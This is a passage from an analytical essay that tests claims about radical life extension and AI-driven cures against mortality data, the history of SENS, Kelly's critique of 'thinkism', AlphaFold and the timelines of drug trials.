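$$\mu(x) = A \cdot 2^{x/8}.$$

Suppose medicine halves the death rate at every age. A person of 68 then faces the risk that a person of 60 used to face. Everyone is in effect eight years younger, so life expectancy rises by about eight years. In general, dividing the death rate by $k$ adds $8 \log_2 k$ years. Cutting it by 90% ($k = 10$) adds about 27 years, and cutting it by 99% ($k = 100$) adds about 53.

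These gains are small for such large medical advances because the remaining risk keeps doubling every eight years and soon returns to its old level.

Kurzweil's figures for the same kind of progress are much larger. Besides the thousand years for preventing 90% of medical problems, he credited Robert Freitas with an estimate that eliminating 50% of medically preventable conditions would extend life expectancy by 150 years. *Death is an Outrage* (Freitas, 2002), the published text of a lecture Freitas gave to a cryonics conference in November 2002, has no figure for 50%. It puts the healthy lifespan at about 1,100 years if medicine eliminates 99% of those conditions, so the thousand-year figure belongs with 99%, not 90%.

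Freitas calculated these long lives by assuming a death rate that does not rise with age. For example, a small child in the United States in 1850 had a 2.4% chance of dying within a year, and Freitas calculated that a child who stayed that age would live 31 years on average. At a constant 2.4% a year, half of a group has died after $\ln 2 / 0.024 \approx 29$ years, which matches his answer once the child's age is added. His "average" is therefore a half-life, which doubles if the constant death rate is halved.

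One can roughly reconstruct his other results the same way. He started from an American life expectancy of almost 75 years and counted 52 million of the world's 55 million deaths in 2001 as natural. If one removes a share of the natural deaths but keeps the accidents, murders and suicides, the two assumptions about ageing give very different answers.

| Deaths from disease prevented | Years added if people still age | Typical age at death if ageing has stopped |
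|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 8 | about 140 |
| 90% | about 27 | about 500 |
| 99% | about 53 | about 1,170 |

The middle column applies the cut to all deaths, which makes little difference in old age, when nearly all deaths come from disease. The last column is close to Freitas's 1,100 years. It also suggests that Kurzweil's 150 years for the 50% case was a total lifespan, which he mistook for years added to the present lifespan.

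Freitas proposed a yearly treatment he called "dechronification", in which tiny machines would enter every tissue cell, clear out waste, replace damaged chromosomes and repair structures the cell cannot mend itself. He admitted that complete designs for many of these machines were a long way off. He also showed how much lifespan depends on the age at which ageing stops. With the medicine of 2000 and no further ageing, a typical 20-year-old would reach 600 and a 40-year-old 300, but a 60-year-old would reach only 113.

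Curing diseases one by one would not let people live indefinitely unless their yearly risk of death also stopped rising with age. Kurzweil left this condition out, so his readers could easily conclude that cures alone would let them live for a thousand years. A superintelligence that prevented nine deaths in ten but left ageing alone would raise the average lifespan from 80 years to about 107.

### Repairing the damage

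Aubrey de Grey, a computer scientist by training who worked in Cambridge University's genetics department, thought that doctors could do this without a superintelligence. He called his programme Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, or SENS. *Undoing aging with molecular and cellular damage repair*, published in MIT Technology Review, argues that metabolism, the chemistry of staying alive, causes damage as a side effect, which accumulates and eventually causes disease. Healthy twenty-year-olds have very little of this damage, so nobody needs it. Engineers could therefore remove it periodically without first understanding metabolism, which is extremely complicated, or knowing which kind of damage causes which disease.

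De Grey's journal article *Escape Velocity* (2004) divided the damage of aging into seven types and named a foreseeable therapy for each. The types are the loss of cells, cells that fail to die, mutations that lead to cancer, mutations in mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy), waste inside cells, waste between cells, and chemical links that stiffen tissue. Some of the therapies had laboratory precedents. Researchers had moved a mitochondrial gene into the cell nucleus, where it is safer, and had immunized mice against the protein deposits typical of Alzheimer's disease. To clear waste inside cells, de Grey proposed using enzymes from bacteria that can digest it.

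His plan for cancer shows how drastic the engineering could become. Tumours need to keep rebuilding telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, so he proposed deleting the body's ability to rebuild them. But the stem cells that renew blood, skin and gut need the same ability, so doctors would have to replenish these cells for the rest of the patient's life. Removing a kind of damage may therefore cause harm, even if healthy people don't have that damage.

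In November 2005, 28 gerontologists published a statement against SENS in the journal *EMBO Reports*. According to Times Higher Education's *Do you want to live to be 800?*, they held that de Grey's agenda had no scientific support and that promoting it was seriously harming their field. Shortly afterwards, de Grey debated the statement's lead author, Huber Warner, who ended by inviting him to write up his talk for the same journal. In a short reply, *Is SENS a farrago?* (2006), de Grey called his own conclusion "extreme". He attributed the sharpness of the criticism partly to a fear that SENS would make ageing research less respectable.

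The magazine *Technology Review* tried to settle the dispute with a prize. In 2005 it offered $20,000, half of it from a foundation that de Grey had helped to create, to any molecular biologist who could show that SENS was "so wrong that it was unworthy of learned debate". Five teams entered, and three met the contest's terms. The five judges included the genome pioneer Craig Venter and Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer. In July 2006, as Live Science reported, they decided that no team had shown SENS to be that wrong. Myhrvold placed SENS in "a middle ground of yet-to-be-tested ideas", and Venter thought its proponents had not made a compelling case for it either. The judges considered the entry by Preston Estep and his colleagues the most eloquent but complained that the team was too quick to call names. The magazine still paid Estep's team its own half of the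 prize money, over the foundation's protests.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, another judge, doubted that Estep's team understood engineering and wrote that some of their criticisms were poor ones "of a legitimate engineering process" (quoted in Fight Aging!, *On the SENS Challenge Result*, 2006). Estep (2006), in *Preston Estep et al. Dissent*, answered that no judge had relevant expertise and that the judges had ignored his main charge, that de Grey misrepresented evidence. In Estep's example, de Grey had cited two charts of mouse data as showing that a certain kind of genetic change slows down with age. The change did level off at the oldest ages in the mutant mice, but it kept rising in the normal mice, which made up most of the data.

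The failure of the entries is weak evidence for SENS, because it is extremely hard to prove that an untested plan is beneath discussion, and Estep admitted that his team had not tried to prove SENS wrong. Estep's example is a good reason to check de Grey's citations, but it does not show that repairing damage would fail.

The most important scientific objection is that the list of seven may be incomplete. Brains may hold only a limited amount of information, and people who live to 150 may develop problems that nobody has yet lived long enough to have. *Why SENS makes sense*, a defence of the programme, concedes that new problems will appear. It claims only that the list probably covers the damage that matters within a normal lifespan, and that people who receive the first therapies will live long enough for researchers to develop the next ones.

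SENS outlasted the controversy, and a 2025 comparison, *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging*, treats it as one of two prominent frameworks for the many processes behind ageing. The underlying theory is still disputed. *Inflated expectations*, a critique of commercial optimism, argues that the ideas that guided the field in the 1990s were crumbling by the end of the 2000s, and that human ageing looks increasingly unlikely to be as flexible as that of shorter-lived animals. This matters most for drugs that imitate the effects of a low-calorie diet, which greatly extends the lives of mice. De Grey himself expected such drugs to add only a few years in humans. His programme depends on repair, which could work even in a species whose rate of ageing is hard to change.

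### Escape velocity

De Grey used the term "actuarial escape velocity" for the idea that each therapy keeps people alive long enough to benefit from the next. Other writers later called this longevity escape velocity. He compared ageing to jumping off a cliff with a jet pack. A weak jet only delays the landing, but a strong enough one carries the jumper further and further from the ground.

The condition follows from the Gompertz law. A person who gets one year older moves to an age at which the risk of death is $2^{1/8}$ times as high, an increase of about 9%. Suppose that medicine meanwhile lowers the death rate at every age by a fraction $d$ each year. Then

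$$\text{risk next year} = \text{risk this year} \times 2^{1/8} \times (1-d).$$

The two effects cancel when $d$ is about 8.3%. De Grey assumed that death rates rise slightly faster with age, and put the threshold at about 10% a year. If death rates keep falling faster than the threshold, a person's risk of dying goes down as they get older.

At the threshold, each person's annual risk of death stays where it was, so the young gain far more than the old. Someone whose risk stays at 0.2%, typical of early middle age, can expect to live another 500 years, while someone whose risk stays at 5%, typical of people in their eighties, can expect another 20. This largely explains de Grey's claim that the first person to live to 1,000 is probably only five to ten years younger than the first to live to 150. The older of the two would receive the therapies only just in time and spend many frail years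 close to death.

De Grey thought the first therapies might add 30% to healthy life, or about 20 extra years for their recipients. Researchers could use that time to develop a second round worth another 30%, and so on. In Edge's *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*, he supported this with the history of flight. People were wrong for centuries about how hard it is to fly, but once they had one aeroplane they steadily built better ones, from the Wright Flyer to Concorde. He expected the repair of ageing to progress in the same way.

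Concorde is an awkward example, because it stopped flying in 2003 and airliners today are no faster than those of the 1960s. Escape velocity requires each round of therapy to arrive before the last one wears off and to add about as much life as the last one did, for as long as people want to keep living. De Grey's evidence that this will happen is an analogy. Good's intelligence explosion needs a similar guarantee that later improvements will not shrink.

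### The record so far

OECD's *Life expectancy and healthy life expectancy at older ages* has the most useful figures, because they exclude gains from fewer deaths among infants and young adults. On average across the OECD's mostly rich member countries, people aged 65 in 2023 could expect to live another 20 years, 2.8 years more than in 2000 and 6 years more than in 1970. Since 2000, life expectancy at 65 has therefore risen by 0.12 years, or about six weeks, per year. Escape velocity would require a gain of a full year per year, roughly eight times as much. Strictly, the target at 65 is about three-quarters of a year, because that is how much remaining life expectancy falls when someone that age survives a year. The actual gain is still less than a sixth of that, and it has slowed in the past decade.

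Recent American figures look much better. US life expectancy rose from 78.4 years in 2023 to a record 79 in 2024, according to CDC's *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline in 2024* (2026). Tsai (2026), in *Provisional Data*, reported that the death rate fell by a further 4.6% in 2025, to a record low, with declines in every age group. That is about half of de Grey's 10%. But the country was also recovering from the pandemic and a wave of overdoses, and the gains from those recoveries can't be repeated. Even if death rates fell by 4.6% every year forever, a person's risk of death would still double about every 17 years, instead of every eight, so people would live much longer but not indefinitely.

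Life expectancy at birth was rising by 2.3 years a decade in 2002, and Freitas hoped the rate could reach ten years a decade within 10 to 20 years if researchers got new technology and money. He cited as precedent the early twentieth century, when the rate tripled in 15 years. But the sanitation and vaccines of that period mostly saved children. By his own figures, the expected age at death of a 70-year-old American had risen only from 80 to 83 since 1850.

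The pace has since fallen. In a 2024 *Nature Aging* study, the epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky and his colleagues examined life expectancy from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries where people live longest, along with Hong Kong and the United States. ABC News' *Don't expect human life expectancy to grow much more, researcher says* reported that the average gain had dropped from about 2.5 years a decade in 1990 to 1.5 in the 2010s. Olshansky's team defined "radical life extension" as a gain of 0.3 years per year, less than a third of escape velocity, and concluded that even this was implausible in the twenty-first century. Had that pace continued, 6% of Japanese women would be living to 150, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*.

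Their explanation is that rich countries have already saved most of the people who used to die young. Eliminating every death before the age of 50 would add at most another year and a half to life expectancy. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* reported that raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would take a 9.5% cut in death rates, close to what the Gompertz law predicts. Raising women's from 88 to 89 would take a 20.3% cut, more than twice as much, so the eight-year rule may overestimate the gains for the longest-lived populations. Reaching an average of 110 would require curing or eliminating most of today's major causes of death.

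De Grey accepted the data but called the paper "appalling" because its title declares breakthroughs against ageing implausible and nothing in it supports that claim. The biologist Steven Austad, who bet Olshansky in 2000 that the first person to reach 150 had already been born, said the study did not affect the bet. Both men had agreed from the start that Austad could win only if there was a breakthrough, probably by mid-century. Olshansky's team acknowledged that their limits "are not brick walls".

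De Grey is right about the title, because past death rates cannot show whether a new kind of treatment will work. But they are evidence against the idea that progress already under way is carrying us towards escape velocity. Kurzweil argued that medicine was becoming an information technology and would speed up as computing had. During the three decades Olshansky studied, computers became many thousands of times more powerful, while gains in life expectancy slowed.

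Later studies disagree about how general the slowdown is. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) compared 450 regions of western Europe. By 2018–2019, the average yearly gain in life expectancy at birth had fallen to 55 days for men and 35 for women, about half what it was in the 1990s. Most of the slowdown came from regions that were already behind. In the regions with the highest life expectancy, men still gained about two and a half months a year and women one and a half, with little sign of a limit. This is encouraging for public health, since other regions might catch up. But to reach escape velocity, even the leading regions would need gains roughly five times as fast for men and eight times as fast for women.

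*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) measures life expectancy by generation instead of by calendar year. In the best-performing of 23 rich countries, each birth year from 1900 to 1938 lived an average of 0.46 years longer than the one before. For people born between 1939 and 2000, six forecasting methods gave gains of only 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, and no generation was forecast to reach an average of 100. More than half of the slowdown came from deaths under age five, which are already so rare that reducing them further adds little to life expectancy. Those deaths are in the past, so no later treatment can change that part of the result. The rest assumes that no breakthrough comes, an assumption Kurzweil and de Grey reject.

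### The dates

De Grey's forecasts were usually conditional. In 2004 he thought that, with about $100 million a year, researchers had a good chance of tripling the remaining lifespan of middle-aged mice within ten years. He thought effective treatments for humans were at least 25 years away and could take 100. In a talk the following year, he guessed that the step from mice to humans might take only a couple of decades (de Grey, 2006, *Modest and dramatic human life extension*). Kurzweil gave his most precise date in June 2026, when he predicted escape velocity by 2032, according to The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* (2026).

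| Statement | Forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas, 2002 | Life expectancy could rise by ten years a decade within 10–20 years, given new resources | 2012–2022 |
| de Grey, 2004 | Effective rejuvenation of humans in at least 25 years, possibly 100 | 2029–2104 |
| de Grey, 2005 | Mice in perhaps a decade, humans perhaps a couple of decades later | about 2035 |
| Kurzweil, 2006 | Nanobots that let people live without ageing | about 2030 |
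| De Grey in Live Science, 2006 | An end to the harmful effects of ageing within 25 years | 2031 |
| Kurzweil and Grossman in Publishers Weekly, 2009 | Decisive technologies in "20 or so years" | about 2029 |
| Kurzweil in The News International, 2026 | Longevity escape velocity | 2032 |

Kurzweil's predicted date has slipped by only about three years since 2009, so the common joke that the cure for ageing is always twenty years away isn't quite fair to him. The wait he predicts has shrunk from twenty years to six over that time, so we will soon know whether he was right. The period covered by Freitas's forecast has already ended, and the gains moved in the opposite direction from the one he predicted. De Grey's ten-year forecast for mice ended in 2014 without the result he wanted. Both men had made their forecasts conditional on resources, which makes a miss harder to interpret.

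Reaching longevity escape velocity by 2032, as Kurzweil predicts, would require a very sudden change. In the newspaper's account of his reasoning, people now get back about five months of life expectancy for each year they live, so medicine needs only to double or triple its pace. Five months fits the United States in 2024 and 2025, when death rates were falling unusually fast, but it is more than three times the average yearly gain at age 65 since 2000. Starting from that average, the pace would have to increase about eightfold in six years. Kurzweil expects AI to achieve this by testing millions of possible treatments, with simulated humans replacing patients by 2030.

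### Trials in people

Gefen reported that in 2025 and 2026 most anti-ageing research was still in cells, animals or early human studies. It usually aimed at particular diseases of old age. The most ambitious project was partial reprogramming. Four genes, the Yamanaka factors, can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic one. A short exposure to some of them may make a cell behave like a younger one without changing its type.

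Life Biosciences, a Boston company that Harvard biologist David Sinclair co-founded, planned the first human trial of this method for 2026. According to The News International, it would use a virus to carry three of the four genes into the eyes of people with glaucoma or NAION, a kind of stroke of the optic nerve. The company left out the fourth gene, c-Myc, which can cause cancer. Sinclair had already restored sight in mice with damaged optic nerves. Another company, NewLimit, announced a prototype drug that restored youthful function to some human cells in a dish, but it would need several more years of testing before patients could receive it.

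The eye is a sensible place to start because doctors can inspect it closely and a mistake there is less likely to kill the patient. Success would show that reprogramming can repair one human tissue, but showing that people live longer would take a larger and slower trial. Suppose a treatment makes 70-year-olds eight years younger in every respect, halving their annual risk of dying from about 2% to about 1%. If 1,000 people receive it and 1,000 do not, after five years about 50 will have died in the first group and 100 in the second. That is a clear result, but a trial that began in 2027 would not have it until 2032, the year Kurzweil expects medicine to be adding a year of life every year.

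## Curing cancer and all disease by intelligence

The tractability premise is the claim that enough intelligence can quickly solve problems like ageing and cancer. Ageing is a hard test of this premise because researchers need decades to prove that a treatment works. Cancer is a fairer test because it kills sooner, doctors can already cure some kinds, and laboratories have long studied it.

### What it would mean to defeat cancer

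Cancer is more than 200 diseases, which affect different kinds of cells and different organs, according to Transformer's August 2026 article *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*. One cure for all of them is therefore unlikely, and people who talk about defeating cancer may mean cure, control or prevention. A cure removes the disease for good. Control means patients live with their cancer, as many people live with diabetes, and die of something else. Prevention means fewer people get it.

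All of these lower the death rate, which is the best single measure because it doesn't depend on when doctors make the diagnosis. Survival after diagnosis can be misleading. If doctors find a tumour two years earlier but the patient still dies on the same day, measured survival rises by two years even though the patient lived no longer.

"Ending all disease" is vaguer still. The reasonable reading is that no disease would commonly kill or disable people who can get treatment, since the literal reading would include every illness caused by a new virus.

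People outside the singularity movement made such promises too. In 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, the director of the US National Cancer Institute, set the goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. He thought genetics and earlier detection could turn cancer into an illness that people live with, without a superhuman machine or a universal cure. In 2015 cancer killed almost 600,000 Americans. The age-adjusted death rate was about a sixth lower than in 2003, and by 2023 it was about a quarter lower. That decline of roughly 1.5% a year is real progress, but it is far from the goal. Worldwide, cancer still kills more than 188,000 people a week, or nearly ten million a year, according to Transformer.

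Progress is also uneven. An average across 200 diseases can improve while some of them stay as deadly as ever. The Center for Humane Technology published Emilia Javorsky's case against the promise that AI will cure cancer. Javorsky looked up what had changed since her father died of cancer more than a decade ago and found that the survival rate was almost the same.

### Kelly's case against thinkism

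In "Thinkism", a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly conceded more to the Singularity than most critics do. He saw nothing in the universe or in our minds to prevent a machine as smart as us, and he thought one smarter than us might well emerge before 2045. He then imagined that people recognize such a machine on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and wrote that "not much" would happen the next day.

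Kelly was attacking the Singularity Institute's scenario of an AI that goes from protein folding to a working nanodevice within days. He thought it confused intelligence with work. He singled out the Institute's claim that even humans could probably overcome the difficulties "given hundreds of years to think about it", which assumes that only thinking is missing. Kelly called this assumption thinkism.

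Kelly argued that nobody could work out how a cell ages by reading every paper ever published, because the papers lack much of the necessary information. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. New facts come from experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years because a cell's metabolism runs at its own speed. Researchers could simulate a cell on a fast computer, but they would have to check the simulation against real cells, which takes just as long. He concluded that a superhuman AI would speed up science, perhaps significantly, but would not make discoveries instantly. He expected immortality to require "many generations of experiments on living organisms".

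In 2017 Kelly added that a model can run faster than the thing it models only by leaving something out, so a simulation of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body. This is probably true, but a useful model doesn't have to be complete. Weather forecasters can predict tomorrow's rain without tracking individual air molecules because they have equations for the atmosphere and know what they can safely ignore. As Transformer points out, biologists have no such equations for the body.

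Biologists still can't predict the results of some simple experiments. Niko McCarty writes in *Levers for Biological Progress* that if a biologist moves a gene from a small plant called Arabidopsis into the gut bacterium *E. coli*, nobody really knows without trying whether the bacterium will make a working protein from it. *E. coli* is the most widely studied microbe, yet biologists still don't know what hundreds of its genes do. When researchers deleted an important growth gene, Akt1, in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns and the rest seemed entirely normal. An AI that had read the whole literature before that experiment would have had little basis for predicting the result.

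### Fewer experiments, and faster ones

One can put the dispute into a formula. If a project needs $n$ rounds of experiments, each of which builds on the last, and each round takes $\ell$ years in the laboratory and $h$ years of thinking, the total time is

$$T = n\,(\ell + h).$$

Ten rounds of research, each with two years of experiments and one year of thinking, take thirty years. A mind that thinks instantly would still need twenty years for the experiments, which is Kelly's point. But if it also chose its experiments so well that three rounds were enough, it would finish in six years. If it also halved the time each experiment takes, it would finish in three.

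The best arguments in *Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, are about $n$ and $\ell$. People have often had everything they needed for a discovery and failed to make it. The Romans could have built hot-air balloons, but none is known to have flown until 1783. Craftsmen made lenses at least 2,700 years ago, yet nobody discovered cells with a microscope until the seventeenth century. A more intelligent mind might also need only ten experiments to make a discovery that would take a lesser one a thousand.

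These examples show that insight is sometimes the bottleneck, but not how often, because we pick them in hindsight. A Roman inventor could not have known that balloons would fly and that a hundred other reasonable ideas would fail, and trying them all would have taken time.

Another example is weaker. In one study, half of the participants recognized Napoleon in a picture of only 6 by 7 pixels, about 168 bits. The reply cites this as a sign that scientific breakthroughs might need less data than we think. But the participants had seen Napoleon's portrait before, so they could use the 168 bits to choose among faces they already knew. Someone who had never seen him would have learned almost nothing from the picture. Most of the information came from earlier experience, which Kelly said biology lacks.

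The reply is more convincing about speed and scale. One machine tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 nanolitres of each, and a warehouse of these machines could run hundreds of millions of experiments at once. Kelly's claim that nobody can speed up a cell is also too strong, at least for research. Human cells divide about once a day and *E. coli* about every 20 minutes, but McCarty mentions a salt-marsh bacterium, *Vibrio natriegens*, that doubles in 9.4 minutes. Copying DNA in *E. coli* and putting it into other cells can take a week, so switching to a faster microbe could save a day or two each time.

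Building robots that can do biological research is harder than this suggests. The biologist Sam Rodriques, whom McCarty quotes, took six months to discover that a project in his laboratory was failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket. To catch the problem, a robot would have had to notice an oily film on the dish. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that robots still struggle with biological research because it requires many small decisions based on faint signals. These are engineering problems, and a superintelligence might well solve them.

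Running experiments in parallel helps only if they don't depend on one another. A thousand machines can test a thousand compounds in one day, but they can't observe the second year of a patient's treatment during the first. *Think Twice* also cites the Second World War, which produced radar, jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers in six years, and estimates that innovation ran three or four times faster than before. If this is the best precedent, it supports Kelly's "significantly accelerated" better than the Institute's few days.

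The reply's weakest argument is based on minds that run ten million times as fast as ours. Such a mind would experience as much time in about two of our hours as has passed since the founding of Rome. It would do an enormous amount of thinking between experiments, but a twelve-week drug trial would still take twelve weeks, which would feel to that mind like more than two million years.

Kelly is right about the final stage, when a treatment has to work in people over months or years, but his critics are right that much of the earlier research could go faster and that better ideas save whole rounds of trial and error. Neither side could say in 2008 or 2013 how much of the total time each part takes.

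### Protein folding, in the scenario and in fact

One part of the Institute's scenario has since come true. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which determines what it can stick to. Finding a shape by experiment used to be so slow that, Transformer reports, a doctoral student could spend most of their twenties on a handful of proteins. In July 2021 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind released shapes for the proteins of the human body, predicted by its program AlphaFold. The work earned a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

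AlphaFold's success supports both sides. In a few years, a computer solved a problem that had occupied biologists for half a century, and its answers were good enough to replace a great deal of laboratory work. But AlphaFold was a specialized program, far from a superhuman general mind, and its problem had well-defined answers that scientists knew how to check. It also learned from the Protein Data Bank, a huge collection of protein shapes that biologists had already found by experiment. This fits Kelly's claim that experiments must come first, although computation made rapid progress once there were enough of them.

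The Institute's AI also had to solve the reverse problem of finding a chain that folds into a chosen shape. Researchers can now do this too. David Baker, who shared the same Nobel Prize, has designed proteins that attach to viruses or cancer cells. His team orders DNA that encodes the design, puts it into living cells and collects the protein they make. A protein of 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 letters of DNA, which cost hundreds of dollars. Ordering custom molecules from a supplier, which sounded like science fiction in the Institute's scenario, is now routine. Nobody has yet made such proteins assemble themselves into a machine that builds more advanced machines. Most of the promised power depended on that step, which the Institute had described in the least detail.

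AlphaFold solved an early problem in drug development by predicting the shapes of proteins. Chemists who know a protein's shape can look for a molecule that fits it and blocks it, but they still have to find out whether blocking it helps patients. Sickle cell anaemia comes from one faulty protein, but most cancers, heart disease and Alzheimer's have no single cause. Before a breast tumour spreads, for example, it releases proteins into the blood that make other organs more hospitable to its cells. Knowing the shapes of all those proteins would not explain why they have this effect.

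There is also no "Cancer Data Bank" to learn from, as Transformer puts it. Measuring what is inside a cell kills the cell, so a biopsy shows a tumour at only one moment, not how it changes. Old laboratory records are often on paper or obsolete disks, and researchers did not always write down what later turned out to matter. Some biotechnology companies are now running many experiments mainly to create better data for AI, which may work but requires them to collect the data first.

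### Where the years go

Developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). Researchers choose a target in the body, design a molecule to act on it, test the molecule in cells and animals, and then test it in people in three phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives the US Food and Drug Administration's figures for these phases. The last column below shows a plausible schedule for one successful drug, with assumed figures for animal safety tests and the final review.

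| Stage | People tested | Usual length | Share that move on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From target to candidate molecule | none | 3–5 years | – | 4 years |
| Animal safety tests | none | – | – | 1 year |
| Phase 1: safety and dose | 20–100 | several months | about 70% | 6 months |
| Phase 2: signs that it works | up to several hundred | several months to 2 years | about 33% | 2 years |
| Phase 3: comparison with the alternative | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 25–30% | 3 years |
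| Regulator's review | none | – | – | 1 year |

The stages in this example take eleven and a half years in total. If an AI could find the target and design the molecule instantly, the drug would still take seven and a half years to reach patients, so the whole process would be only about one and a half times as fast.

Most candidates also fail. Multiplying the shares gives

$$0.70 \times 0.33 \times 0.275 \approx 0.06,$$

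so only about one candidate in sixteen passes all three phases. An AI that designs molecules instantly could send many candidates into trials at the same time. With 48 independent candidates, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. But about 34 of them would reach phase 2 and 11 would reach phase 3, and those 11 trials alone could need up to 33,000 patients. If all 48 rested on the same mistaken theory of the disease, they would probably all fail together.

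An AI that could tell in advance which molecules work would help far more than one that only designs them quickly. It would remove most of the failures and it would also shorten the trials. Trials are long partly because most new drugs are only slightly better than the old ones, and small differences are hard to detect. In a trial with two equal groups, the number of deaths that researchers must record before they can be reasonably confident of a difference is about

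$$d \approx \frac{31}{(\ln r)^2},$$

where $r$ is the death rate on the new drug divided by the rate on the old one. A drug that cuts the death rate by a fifth needs about 620 deaths. One that halves it needs about 65. If 1,000 patients take part and a fifth of those on the old drug die each year, the first trial takes about five years and the second about five months.

Much better drugs could get through trials much sooner, as long as the disease kills quickly. If only 1% of untreated participants died each year, as might happen in a trial of a drug that prevents cancer in healthy people, the trial would take about nine years even if the drug halved the death rate. Showing that patients stay free of cancer for five years also takes at least five years.

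Researchers can see tumours grow on a scan well before they know how long patients will live. A lung cancer trial from November 2026 is an example. The drug it tested, ivonescimab, had nothing to do with AI. Gardner (2026), in *Summit shares rebound with frontline lung cancer data*, reported that patients who took ivonescimab with chemotherapy went longer before their cancer grew than patients who took the standard drug, Keytruda, with chemotherapy. It was still unclear whether they also lived longer.

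If tumor growth on a scan or some chemical in the blood reliably predicted survival, trials could stop much earlier. AI might help find such markers. But to test whether a marker predicts survival, researchers need data on how long patients lived, and at first that data has to come from trials that run at today's speed.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

Regulators had not approved any AI-discovered drug by October 2026, and few had reached human trials. Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, has the best-documented results. It is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause that scars the lungs and often kills. Insilico used AI both to pick a protein called TNIK as the target and to design a molecule that blocks it. Getting from the target to a candidate ready for safety testing took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical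 and clinical models*. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a 2026 review, puts the usual time at three to five years.

So AI saved between one and a half and three and a half years. Then the normal trials began, the first of which tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a second trial, in China, that randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on the placebo lost 20.3 millilitres, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Doctors consider a change of about 80 millilitres large enough for patients to notice.

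This is a promising result from a very small trial. Each group had about 18 patients, so a few unusual cases could have changed the averages a lot, and 12 weeks is too short to tell whether the drug keeps people alive. A similar American trial planned to enrol 60 patients. Rentosertib shows that AI can choose a new target and design a reasonably safe drug for it, but a larger trial is needed to show that the drug works.

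Other candidates have done worse. An AI-identified drug for the nerve disease ALS, from Verge Genomics, never got beyond an early trial. Bilodeau writes that AI drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1, but this advantage might not last. This is probably because phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, which depends on chemistry, and there is plenty of chemical data to train AI on. Phase 2 tests whether the researchers have understood the disease. If every AI drug passed phase 1 but later failure rates stayed the same, overall success would rise only from about 6% to 9%.

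Of the drugs credited to AI, the closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug on which American regulators expect to decide in early 2027. People disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, used both physics-based simulation and machine learning, and AIAIAI.FYI notes that there is no agreement on how much AI a drug's discovery must involve for the label to apply. Enthusiasts have used the label too loosely in other cases. In August 2026, many people on social media credited AI with a Moderna cancer vaccine. Its developers had used machine learning, but human trials had begun before ChatGPT existed.

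### Amodei's compressed century

The most careful recent version of the old promise that intelligence will cure disease is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, a former biologist who is chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He predicted that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He defined powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed and able to direct laboratory work. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026. The essay also covers poverty and peace, but its medical forecast is the most detailed.

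Amodei accepted much of Kelly's argument. He rejected the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world in days, writing that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". Economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker, and how far the answer depends on land and tools. Amodei proposed asking the same about intelligence. He listed what limits its returns:

- the speed of the outside world, including cells and animals
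- a lack of data
- systems too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict
- laws, habits and the duty not to harm people
- the laws of physics

He expected these limits to be most restrictive at first and less so over time, because intelligence can find ways around some of them. For example, a clever biologist might use cells in a dish to learn what used to require live animals.

Amodei also rejected the view that slow experiments make extra intelligence nearly useless. He estimated that major discoveries, usually new tools for measuring or changing living things, come about once a year and together drive more than half of all progress in biology. He argued that talent limits the number of these discoveries, because the same few people often make several, many come from small and unfashionable projects, and some could have come much earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s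 of the bacterial defence system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit any gene. Since many of these discoveries don't depend on each other, AIs could work on them at the same time, and Amodei guessed that AI could make them ten times as often. He was very sceptical that AI could make a hundred years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

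This is a strong argument that AI could discover tools much faster, but a weaker argument that it could produce cures much faster. Researchers turned CRISPR into an editing tool in 2012, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it in late 2023. If AI made ten such discoveries in 2030 and each took eleven years to lead to an approved treatment, the treatments would arrive in 2041.

Amodei answered that very good drugs get through testing faster, as the formula for trials also suggests. He pointed out that regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months, and thought a new drug might eventually need only about a year from start to finish. But the vaccines were a favourable case, because COVID was spreading so fast that researchers needed only months to count enough infections, while tumours usually take much longer to return.

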